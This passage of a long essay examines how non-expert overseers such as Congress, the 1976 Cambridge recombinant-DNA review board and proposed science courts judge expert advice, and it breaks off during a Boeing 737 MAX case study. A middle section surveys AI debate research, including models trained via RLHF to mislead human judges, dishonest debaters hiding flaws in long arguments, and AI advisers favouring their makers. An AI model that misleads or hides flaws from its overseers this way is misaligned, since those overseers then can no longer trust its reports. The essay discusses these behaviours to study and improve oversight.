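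Partisan overlap in citations is especially low for computer science. In *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) analyzed think-tank publications along with the committee documents. They found that the two sides shared only 20–25% as many computer science papers as chance would predict, compared with about 50% for economics. The committee documents date from before ChatGPT, when Congress paid much less attention to AI, so the pattern may have changed.

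A citation doesn't prove that anyone learned from the paper, because staff can look for research after a member has taken a position. The parties may also cite different work because they care about different effects of the same policy. Scientists lean Democratic, so they may study questions that interest Democrats more. Trust in scientists probably matters too. Furnas and colleagues surveyed about 3,500 congressional aides, officials, lobbyists and others in public life. Among Democrats, 96% at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64% of Republicans. An AI researcher who testifies to Congress will probably face some members who doubt them before hearing the evidence.

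### Experiments on legislators

To test whether information changes legislators' minds, which citation counts can't show, Zelizer (2018) ran an experiment in a Southern state legislature, reported in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*. He worked for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest, and prepared briefings on 16 real bills. He then briefed about 75 legislators on four bills each, chosen at random, as he explained in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. That made about 300 briefings, or roughly 19 per bill. Because the bills were assigned at random, he could compare support for a bill between legislators he had briefed on it and those he had not.

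The briefings changed legislators' positions. Zelizer's dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), also studied how legislators take cues from one another, which allows a briefing to influence legislators who never heard it. In four other experiments in two states, a nonpartisan staff member influenced legislators more than a passionate member of the public or professional lobbyists did.

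These results suggest that legislators do sometimes listen. But they come from state legislatures, where members often have little staff and a short briefing may be the only research they see on a bill. It's also easier to persuade a legislator on an obscure bill than on one that party leaders and donors care about. And the results don't show that the briefings left legislators better informed, since a misleading briefing might have worked just as well.

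Schiff and Schiff, two political scientists at Purdue University, tested how to get state legislators' attention on AI in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023). In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some offices received expert information, some received a story, and a control group received only a description of the think tank. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. The researchers measured engagement by whether anyone in the office clicked on a link, or signed up for or attended an online seminar. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control group and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories work better.

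Clicking on a link takes a few seconds, and an aide may have done it, so the experiment shows what gets an office to look at AI policy, not what the office learns or how the legislator votes. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that legislatures with more staff and money engaged much more, which is discouraging because the free information went mostly to places that already had some.

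### What legislators and their aides know about AI

Surveys on AI policy have mostly asked legislators and their aides about their preferences rather than their knowledge. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reported a survey of congressional aides in which 57% favoured a mix of federal and state rules on AI. That figure doesn't show how many of the aides could explain what a safety test measures.

*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports a survey that asked state legislators whom they would listen to about AI. The survey was sent to 7,355 legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices answered, fewer than 2%. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, but both parties on average ranked academics second among seven possible sources on AI's ethical and social effects. Republicans were 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support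 building up the government's own expertise in AI. Respondents were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, so the sample may exaggerate how much legislators in general had thought about these questions.

The questions members ask in public are another clue to their technical knowledge. In April 2026 a House subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives, academics and policy specialists. According to the Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), members raised chatbots that handle sensitive government data, pornographic images of real people, energy use, and military systems that might refuse an order to kill. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". These are sensible questions, and none requires a computer science degree. Crane's was the hardest to follow up. Robert Atkinson,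 who founded a technology think tank, answered that he did not think AI would kill us. To press him further, a member would have had to know what evidence could support that answer.

Members increasingly get such follow-up questions from AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reports that lawmakers and aides use AI to prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments. A chatbot can explain technical terms at any hour, which helps overworked aides. But aides still have to tell good answers from bad ones, and the company that makes the chatbot may be the one due to testify.

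The Congressional Research Service tried using AI to summarise bills, and its director told a House committee in June 2026 that less than 3% of the summaries met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). She asked for $1.6 million to hire AI staff and obtain a specialised model. A better model might score far higher on the same test. The Service knew the summaries were poor because its analysts could write good ones themselves, but many congressional offices have nobody who could make that comparison on a technical subject.

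### Who fills the gap

Much of the outside help comes from the companies that Congress would regulate. Transformer reports that Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, as much as Mark Takano asked the House to spend on reviving the Office of Technology Assessment. Google spent $16.5 million and Meta $26 million, though those sums also cover subjects unrelated to AI. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, an article from a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, says six of the largest technology companies employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or more than 350 people. In 2023, all the House committees together had 1,170 employees to cover every subject.

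Lobbyists' influence is harder to measure than their spending. The political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff argued that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by supplying research, draft text and arguments. If so, lobbying may have a large effect while changing few votes, because it lets the members companies favor do more than other members can. A company briefing can also be entirely accurate but omit facts that would hurt the company. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, gave Transformer the example of Nvidia, which knows a great deal about chips but also makes its money selling them.

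Industry opposition doesn't always block a bill. In 2021 Colorado considered a bill to make insurers test their algorithms for unfair discrimination. Jacobson and colleagues counted ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce among the witnesses who opposed it or asked for drastic changes. The bill passed on a party-line vote, though without enforcement provisions. No academics testified on it. The next year, six academics supported a bill in the same legislature to limit facial recognition, and it attracted some Republican votes. The academics may have helped, but the two bills covered different subjects and had different opponents, so the comparison is only suggestive.

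Fellowships bring technical specialists into government, and courses train aides who already work there. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies. Hammond's think tank trains conservative aides in AI policy and helps run a network that takes more senior officials to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Universities also teach aides. For example, MIT invited an aide on the Science Committee's research subcommittee to a seminar on AI (House Committee on Ethics, 2026).

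Critics object to who pays for some of these fellows. In 2023 *Politico* reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped fund AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. It also reported that the Horizon fellows' main funder, Open Philanthropy, had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic and held strong views on AI's dangers. Neither report proved that a fellow had slanted any advice. But a fellow who hopes to work in the field afterwards has some reason not to offend its largest employers and donors, even without instructions. Kosar thinks privately funded fellowships do more good than harm, but asks why Congress doesn't hire such people itself.

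### The case against deferring to technologists

In *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* (2023), Matthew Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist, accepts that government needs more technical staff but argues that officials already let technologists lead on too many questions. He counted only four people without a technical background among the 26 members of the National AI Advisory Committee at the time. Daniel Schiff's dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI*, gives him some support by finding that experts have done more than the public to set the agenda for AI policy in the United States.

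Mittelsteadt's best example is a task force that Congress created in 2020 to plan shared computing power and data for AI researchers. Congress required its 12 members to be technical experts. Their 104-page final report described in detail how to run such a resource, but only two paragraphs addressed whether high costs kept researchers and small companies out of AI, which was the problem the resource was meant to solve. Answering that question takes expertise in economics. Mittelsteadt thinks the market evidence shows that computing costs are seldom a serious barrier. This is doubtful for frontier models, which only a handful of companies can afford to train, but he is right that the task force should have investigated the question before designing a solution.

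His argument is about who should answer which question. At the April roundtable, members worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at getting past computer security that the company had released it only to selected customers. Suppose Congress had to decide whether to require developers to restrict the release of such models.

| Question | Who is best placed to answer it |
|---|---|
| Could the model break into a bank without expert help? | Machine-learning and security specialists |
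| Would its safeguards stop a determined user? | Machine-learning and security specialists |
| How quickly could banks repair the weaknesses it finds? | Bank engineers and regulators |
| Who would be liable for an attack? | Lawyers |
| What would a delay cost businesses and customers? | Economists |
| How much risk should the public accept for the benefits? | Elected officials |

Most of these questions need no machine-learning knowledge, which supports Mittelsteadt. But their answers can depend on the answers to the two that do. Suppose economists estimate that a successful attack would cost $10 billion and that holding the model back for a year would cost $500 million. If releasing the model adds 1 percentage point to the chance of an attack that year, the expected loss is $100 million, and the delay costs more than it saves. If it adds 20 points, the expected loss is $2 billion, and the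 delay saves more than it costs. The economists can't tell Congress whether the model adds 1 point or 20.

An engineer who calls a model "safe enough" has estimated a risk and also decided, often without noticing, that other people should bear it. A legislator needs no technical training to ask for the estimate separately.

Idaho's legislature made a similar separation in 2019, when it considered a bill requiring proof that the programs courts use to assess defendants were free of racial bias. Legislators disagreed about whether the bias existed and whether anyone could prove its absence. One of the bill's strongest supporters was the head of a trade group for the bail industry, which such programs threatened to put out of business. He told legislators to leave the question of bias to academics and at least make the programs open to inspection. They dropped the requirement for proof, kept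 the requirement for openness, and passed the bill unanimously. The law allowed academics to examine the programs but did not require anyone to do so.

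## Lay panels and judges who hear rival experts

In 1976 scientists at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) disagreed about whether a new kind of genetic experiment was safe. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where both universities are, asked eight residents from outside the field to hear both sides and recommend what to do.

### How gene-splicing reached the city council

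The technique, recombinant DNA, joins DNA from different species. Researchers usually grew the result in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Some of the biologists who developed the technique feared that it might create new diseases. They held off on certain experiments in 1974 and agreed on precautions the next year at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American biomedical research, then wrote guidelines based largely on those precautions. The guidelines ranked laboratories by their physical barriers, from P1, with the fewest, to P4, for the most dangerous work.

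*Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) recounts how little Harvard told the public about its plan to build a P3 laboratory. In February 1976 the university placed a notice in a local newspaper's classified advertisements about plans to "renovate" some rooms, without mentioning recombinant DNA. Worried scientists invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to watch a Harvard committee discuss the plan, and in June a weekly paper ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard". This was fire-alarm oversight started by insiders.

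The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings and asked the scientists to guarantee that there was no risk at all, which nobody could honestly do. Another councillor, David Clem, took a more useful approach. He admitted that he was "not technically capable" of evaluating the risk, and looked into how the guidelines had been written instead (*The People vs. Recombinant DNA*, Science History Institute's Distillations podcast, 2025). Most of the panel that wrote them already used the technique or planned to (Park and Thacher, *Dealing With Experts*, 1977). Clem told Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who had helped organise Asilomar, that people with a vested interest in an activity should not regulate it. He could see the conflict of interest without knowing any biology, but he could not tell from it whether the guidelines were too weak.

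On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. (Science for the People was a left-wing group of scientists, some of whom had helped raise the alarm.) Harvard and MIT agreed to wait. The council later extended the moratorium by three months and then by another 30 days.

### Eight residents and a hundred hours

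The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members of the new Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. In his letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), he explained that he had decided against a board of scientists because it would be hard to find knowledgeable ones who had not already taken a side. He also rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because he expected the partisans to spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He therefore looked for residents "from different walks of life".

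The board's members included a nun who worked at a local hospital, a public health nurse, a structural engineer, and Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor, who became chairman. The health commissioner, who was the original chairman, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. That left four women and four men as voting members. None of them had done biological research, though one, John Brusch, was a physician who specialised in infectious diseases. The board was not perfectly neutral, because Sheldon Krimsky, an academic at Tufts University, sympathised with Science for the People.

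Sullivan asked the board only whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. The members could request laboratory plans and reports from the universities' safety committees. They could also hire consultants if he approved.

The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people over about four months and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. The witnesses ranged from NIH officials to laboratory technicians. The board also had scientists from the two sides argue against each other, as opposing lawyers do before a jury. This let members see which objections each side could answer, one of the signs Goldman thought a novice could use to choose between two experts.

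Goldman also warned that a polished argument can mislead. Cambridge Day reports that the scientists who favoured the research had the more polished argument, and also that the existing data supported them. It is hard to tell from outside whether the polish or the data persuaded the board. But its members questioned what the better speakers told them, and could notice gaps in the evidence that they could not fill themselves. Krimsky wrote afterwards that many of the reassurances relied on analogy, on evolutionary theory, or on stretching a small amount of data. Some members doubted that the results of tests under ideal conditions would hold up in a working laboratory.

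Scheffler writes that the board wanted proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe for the city. Prosecutors must meet this standard in criminal courts, and here the burden of proof fell on the universities. The evidence would hardly have met the standard without extra precautions.

### What the board added to the federal rules

In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead with additional safeguards. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that on 7 February the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban, then adopted the board's recommendations 9–0. Vellucci voted in favour but filed an affidavit recording his opposition.

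City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including companies that took no federal money and could otherwise ignore them. Its most technical addition was that every P3 experiment had to use bacteria of a grade called EK2 or better. These were so weak that no more than about one cell in 100 million should be able to keep the foreign DNA going outside the laboratory. A litre of dense culture contains roughly a trillion bacteria, so after a spill this could still leave

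10¹² × 10⁻⁸ = 10,000

cells carrying the DNA. Weakened bacteria therefore made the physical barriers less critical but did not replace them.

Hayes said the board's rule came from a University of Michigan study, Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually*. He expected that some experiments then restricted to P4 laboratories might later move down to P3, and he thought the extra precaution would cause researchers little trouble. Although Hayes could not have designed a weaker bacterium himself, he could find a safeguard that specialists had already proposed and ask how much it would hinder their work.

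Many of the other additions required even less knowledge of biology. Institutions had to write a safety manual and train all their laboratory staff. Their safety committees had to include a technician and a member of the community with no ties to the institution. Institutions also had to investigate unusual illnesses among laboratory workers and report them to the city. They had to try to find out whether the engineered bacteria were surviving in workers' bodies. A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review every proposal and visit the laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the facility. The ordinance banned anything that the NIH considered too dangerous for a P3 laboratory with EK2 bacteria.

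George Wald, a Nobel laureate at Harvard who opposed the research, praised the board's "sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who chaired Harvard's biochemistry department and supported the research, was also impressed, although he thought the new rules would be safe enough even for P4 experiments. When opponents both respect a report, a layperson has some reason to trust it, as with the Office of Technology Assessment's panels. But David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained to the university's provost that the city now forbade work the NIH allowed. The city's new health commissioner was unsympathetic, writing that if safe enough organisms did not exist, that seemed a motivation to create them.

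The dangers later seemed small. Researchers tried some of the feared experiments in a P4 laboratory and got reassuring results, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines so far that Harvard no longer needed its P3 laboratory and turned the space into offices. Some of the board's precautions were probably unnecessary, but it avoided the much worse mistake of recommending a ban.

The city was worse at keeping its rules in force. Scheffler found that a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed them, and that by 1979 the Biohazards Committee had lost too many members to function. The repeal was discovered only in 1980, when the biotechnology company Biogen asked about opening a laboratory. The city recalled the review board, which found that wooden sewer pipes near the site were more than a century old and known to leak into basements. Biogen promised to sterilise its waste before it reached the sewer.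 The company did not mind strict rules as long as they would not change suddenly after it had spent millions of dollars on a building.

### How far the case reaches

Park and Thacher, who belonged to Science for the People, concluded that the board had shown non-experts could judge experts. The four questions asked about the other cases mostly have favourable answers for Cambridge. The board could find out what it needed to know, had help judging it, and had no stake in the research. The council could act on the board's advice. But Cambridge had several advantages that an overseer of frontier AI might lack.

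One was that the board had a narrow question. It considered accidents in one kind of laboratory in one city, and said that the larger "philosophical issues" were beyond its charge. Park and Thacher regretted this because they wanted to know who would gain from genetic engineering and how people would use it. A board that took on those questions too in 1976 might never have finished. A panel on AI would also do better with a limited question, such as whether a company's safeguards keep its model from helping an amateur make a virus, than with a broad one, such as whether the model is good for society.

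The board also started from federal guidelines that many specialists had debated for more than a year, so it mostly had to decide what to add. Hayes demanded a safeguard that somebody had already proposed. For AI, Reuel and colleagues found gaps in the available methods, and laypeople cannot demand a safeguard that nobody knows how to build.

The critics were also scientists of high standing whom neither side had hired to argue. Jonathan King, an MIT biologist, testified that his own laboratory poured salmonella down the drain without decontaminating it. He recalled that for years afterwards colleagues walked past him without a greeting, but MIT did not dismiss him, and he was still there in 2025. Employees of a frontier developer have less protection, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic to give his warning. Critics at universities are safer, but they often cannot examine developers'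 models or test results.

Finally, the moratorium stopped the most dangerous experiments while the board worked, so the universities had a reason to explain themselves patiently to a nun and an engineer. If they had been free to continue, they would have gained by dragging out the inquiry. A seven-month pause would be much harder to impose on a frontier developer, which can release a better model in that time and would expect its competitors to do so. Cambridge had a mild version of this problem. Ackermann warned that scientists who could not work in their laboratories would work instead "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town.

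### Kantrowitz's science court

While Cambridge was setting up its board, a federal task force was promoting a more formal procedure, known as the science court. Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran a research laboratory near Boston, had proposed it in 1967 as a government institution that would settle the factual questions in technical disputes.

Each side would have an advocate, called a case manager, who would list the factual claims that supported its position. The other side would accept or challenge each claim. The advocates would then argue over the disputed claims and cross-examine each other before a panel of judges, who would be scientists from neighbouring fields who could follow the evidence but had no stake in the dispute. The judges would publish their view of what was known and what was still uncertain, but would not recommend a policy. Elected officials would then weigh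 the risks and benefits.

Kantrowitz wanted to keep scientists from passing off their political preferences as technical findings. Mittelsteadt wanted a similar division of labour between judging evidence and making political choices. The Cambridge board, by contrast, both judged the evidence and decided, on the residents' behalf, how much risk was acceptable. It wrote in its report that the pursuit of knowledge could not justify exposing the public to risks "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks".

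Critics objected that facts and values do not separate so neatly. A science court reviewing Harvard's laboratory could have asked whether it would endanger Cambridge, or, as Vellucci did at the hearings, whether the experiments would be safer in a P4 laboratory in an unpopulated part of the country. Both questions are factual, but Harvard would have preferred the first, since even a very safe laboratory in Cambridge could be less safe than a remote one. How much evidence a court should demand before calling something a fact also depends on how bad a mistake would be.

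Other critics feared that the verdict would carry too much authority. Barry Casper, a physicist at Carleton College in Minnesota, argued in *Science* in 1976 that such a court could give experts too large a role in decisions that belonged to the public. Its findings might also make an open question look settled, and discourage scientists who disagreed from saying so. Park and Thacher expected the government to choose the judges as it chose other elite boards, so that the judges would question everybody's claims without ever having to explain their own leanings.

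Minnesota came close to trying the idea in 1977. Farmers were fighting a high-voltage power line across their land, and Governor Rudy Perpich suggested a science court to decide whether the line endangered health. Many of the farmers also wanted to dispute the need for the line. The two sides never agreed on terms, and the court never met.

The federal version was never set up either. Gavi's *Could ‘Science Courts’ help build public trust?* describes a University of Minnesota course, started in 2018, in which students argue a scientific issue before a jury of local volunteers. The course is closer to the Cambridge board than to what Kantrowitz had in mind.

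The critics were right that choosing the questions is political. This is a reason for lay overseers to choose the questions themselves, and they can still ask experts to answer the factual ones separately. If Perpich had let the farmers add their question about need to the one about health, they would have had less reason to hold out.

### Debates over a text the judge has not read

Nobody in Cambridge could check the board's answer at the time. To measure how often a lay judge gets the right answer after hearing two experts, researchers need questions with known answers. AI researchers have run experiments with such questions to find out how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

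Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, proposed in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) that two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. Suppose one system claims that 1,024 numbers add up to a certain total, and the judge has time to check only one number. If the total is wrong, the opponent asks for the totals of the two halves. At least one of these must be wrong too, because together they add up to the false total. The opponent picks a wrong half and asks for it to be split again. Ten rounds of halving reduce the 1,024 numbers to one, and the judge can check that number and see that the first system misstated it. With only one adviser, the judge would not have known which number to check.

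In early tests in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that reading arguments for two rival answers did not help people with hard questions about a text. Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their judges chose between two answers to a question about a story they had not read. Two people who had the story acted as experts, arguing for different answers, and could show the judge short quotations from it. Other judges questioned a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after questioning a single expert. The debates were also about a third shorter.

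Akbir Khan and colleagues ran a similar experiment with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. The accuracy of weaker AI judges rose from 48% to 76%. Human judges again did about ten percentage points worse with a single adviser than with two opposed ones. Developers have long since surpassed the AI models used as debaters, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

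In both experiments, greater skill at persuasion helped judges who heard a debate but not those who had one adviser. A little arithmetic shows why. Let t be the chance that the judge believes an adviser who is right, and f the chance that the judge believes one who is wrong. If the adviser is right half the time, the judge's accuracy is

½t + ½(1 − f)

Suppose a judge believes an adviser 90% of the time when the adviser defends a true answer (t = 0.9) and 50% of the time when the adviser defends a false one (f = 0.5). If both cases are equally common, the judge is right 70% of the time. If the adviser becomes more persuasive, so that t rises to 0.95 and f to 0.8, accuracy falls to 57.5%, because the adviser had more room to improve when defending false answers. A judge who believed everything would be right only half the time. In a debate, both sides become more persuasive, so much of the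 added skill cancels out, and the debater with the right answer still has the better quotations.

Companies may make an adviser more persuasive without meaning to deceive anyone. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used a standard method to train a model to produce answers that people approved of. The model got better at convincing people but not at answering correctly. On questions about stories like those in the debate experiments, the training raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 24%. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study of almost 77,000 people in Britain, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive about politics also tended to make their statements less accurate.

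### What later experiments supported and limited

The advantage of two advisers over one has held up fairly well. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two arrangements on a wider range of tasks, with AI systems as judges. Debate between two advisers did better than a single adviser assigned a side at random. But debate clearly improved on a judge answering alone only when the debaters had a text the judge lacked. On other tasks, such as mathematics, the results were mixed. The judges who clearly benefited are therefore more like a minister who lacks a company's documents than one who has them but cannot follow the reasoning.

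In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on public controversies instead of stories. They had people with mainstream or sceptical views judge factual claims about Covid-19 and climate change. Hearing two AI systems argue made people 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate than hearing one. On the Covid claims, people with mainstream beliefs gained about 15 points and sceptics about 5. Debate helped even the sceptics, though not enough to bring the two groups together. The same would probably be true of legislators whose parties have already taken positions on AI.

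Gabriel Recchia and colleagues found less hopeful results in *Confirmation Bias* (2025). They told participants that an AI system was usually but not always right, which is more realistic than an adviser that is wrong half the time. Their methods of helping people check the system gave no overall advantage. Showing arguments for both answers helped when the system was wrong, but not enough to improve overall results. Participants who did their own research online became more confident in the system's answers, even the wrong ones.

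A debate is worth holding when the overseer has some reason to suspect the adviser on the question at hand. If an AI system is right 95% of the time, a judge who always believes it will also be right 95% of the time, compared with 88% for Khan's judges after debates. Always believing it would therefore be sensible for most questions. But overseers care most about the few questions on which the company has a lot to lose, and an adviser could be wrong about those even if it is right about nearly everything else.

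The order in which experts speak can matter too. María Victoria Carro and colleagues found in 2025 that when AI debaters spoke in turn, AI judges favoured the debater that spoke second. A committee can easily counter this by having both sides submit their arguments at the same time, or by hearing them twice, with the order reversed the second time.

### Shared errors and arguments too long to check

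In the experiments by Michael, Khan and their colleagues, one side always had the right answer. In a real dispute, both sides can make the same mistake, as may have happened at the Cambridge hearings. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, told The Harvard Crimson that people worried almost entirely about accidental release and overlooked deliberate misuse, such as bioterrorism. A judge who only weighs the two sides' arguments will not hear about a danger that neither side raises.

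AI systems may be especially prone to making the same mistakes because companies train them on much the same material. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of hundreds of models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. An overseer who consults two such models may learn little more than from consulting one.

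Debate can also fail when a dishonest debater hides a flaw somewhere in a long argument, and the honest debater knows the conclusion is false but cannot find the flaw. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this in 2020, after watching people debate physics problems.

In the example of the 1,024 numbers, the opponent always knew which half contained the error. Suppose instead that a company offers a safety argument with 1,024 steps, one of which is wrong. A critic has good evidence that the model is dangerous but no idea which step is faulty, and has to guess at every split. The chance of reaching the faulty step is

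(½)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

or about 0.1%. In nearly every such debate the judge would check a sound step, and the critic would appear to have lost.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debate rules to prevent this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). They proved that under these rules an honest debater can win without much more computing power than the dishonest one. The proof assumes that the argument is stable, which roughly means that small errors in judging how likely each step is to be true do not change the conclusion. Many real safety arguments might not meet that condition.

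A simpler remedy is for the lay overseer to put the burden of proof on the developer, as the Cambridge board did with the universities. If outside critics cannot check a safety argument in the time available, the overseer treats it as unproven, and the developer has to shorten it or add safeguards. This will sometimes delay a safe model because its safety is hard to explain, but it also gives developers a reason to build models whose safety is easier to explain.

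### AI advisers supplied by the companies

Congressional aides already use chatbots to prepare questions for hearings. A committee could also have two AI systems argue over a developer's safety report. The Cambridge board needed four months for its 100 hours of work, while the systems could produce their arguments in minutes and answer follow-up questions at any time. The arguments would be valuable even if nobody trusted the systems' conclusions, because a layperson can check, for example, a claim that page 12 of the report contradicts page 90.

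The companies under oversight make many of the best AI advisers. A company could instruct its model to defend it, or training might bias the model in the company's favour without anyone intending it. The model could favour its maker just by leaving out information, as a company's lobbyists can.

A committee without technical knowledge could test whether a company's model favours its maker. It could take 200 safety reports, remove the names, and ask the model to assess each one twice, once under its maker's name and once under a competitor's. If the model approved 140 reports under its maker's name and only 100 of the same reports under the competitor's, it favoured its maker in at least 40 cases. Similar approval rates would be less conclusive, since the model might have recognised the test.

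Using a competitor's model is another partial remedy. Google's model might readily criticize OpenAI's safety report. But Google and OpenAI have a common interest in whether Congress delays all new frontier models, and having their models debate each other would not remove it. For such questions, the committee might prefer a model it can download and run on its own computers, because the maker could not then change the model during an inquiry or learn the committee's suspicions from its questions. A downloadable model may be less capable than the one under investigation, though, and its maker may have its own interests.

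No choice of model solves the problem of access. In the debate experiments, both sides had the full text of the story, and the judge could rely on the quotations being real. The equivalent for frontier AI includes test results, internal messages and records of what went wrong, all held by the developer. Two AI systems that have seen only the published summary can argue well only about what it contains. The committee would still need subpoenas or inspectors to get the rest, and people who know what the documents leave out. In 1976, for example, nobody could have learned from the NIH guidelines what Jonathan King's laboratory was pouring down the drain.

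## The Boeing 737 MAX: a regulator that relied on the company's engineers

A regulator that is short of specialists can borrow them from the company it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve every new American airliner, has done this for more than 50 years. Boeing employs and supervises many of the engineers who check its designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX under this arrangement in March 2017. Two of the aircraft had crashed by March 2019, killing 346 people.

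### How delegation works

A manufacturer has to show that its design meets the safety rules, and someone acting for the FAA has to agree that it does. The law lets the FAA delegate that judgment to qualified private individuals. Without them, the FAA would need far more engineers, and manufacturers would wait longer for approval. The people who best understand a new flight-control computer also tend to work for the company that designed it.

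For decades the FAA appointed each delegate itself and gave them a contact at the agency. Under a 2005 rule, it began authorising whole companies instead. Boeing could then choose its own delegates, who communicated with the FAA's engineers through Boeing managers. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, cites a former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems. The engineer told *The Seattle Times* that delegates under the old system knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would.

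Boeing had about 1,500 people in its delegated organisation. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45, including 24 engineers, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators. That is more than 60 people at Boeing for each FAA engineer overseeing them.

Congress encouraged the FAA to delegate certification work to manufacturers. A 2012 law required the FAA to work with industry on problems in certification. The FAA set up a committee co-chaired by one of its managers and a Boeing employee, and expanded delegation on the committee's advice. Another law, in October 2018, required the FAA to delegate every function in a company's approved manual unless an inspection or investigation gave it a safety reason not to. President Trump signed that law after the MAX had been approved, 24 days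 before the first crash.

The FAA was supposed to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical for itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing, or about a third. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%.

### How MCAS became more powerful

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position on the wing. In some manoeuvres, they tended to push the nose up. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors. This software read a sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle was too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but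 MCAS used only one at a time.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed, which airline pilots hardly ever make. That version could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Flight tests showed that the aircraft also handled badly at low speed when it was close to stalling. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a version that also worked at low speed. It could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated, and it could activate repeatedly. Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if a part failed.

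Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in that time it would move

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

which Boeing thought pilots could easily correct. In ten seconds the stabiliser would reach the full 2.5 degrees. One of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in November 2012, and found the result "catastrophic". The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know that a fault is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported it.

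The same review questioned Boeing's calculation of the risk. Boeing had classed one kind of MCAS failure as "hazardous", so its probability could be no higher than one in 10 million. To reach that figure, Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by one in 1,000, its allowance for how rarely the aircraft would be in the relevant flying conditions. A failure with a probability of one in 10,000 would therefore pass:

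10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

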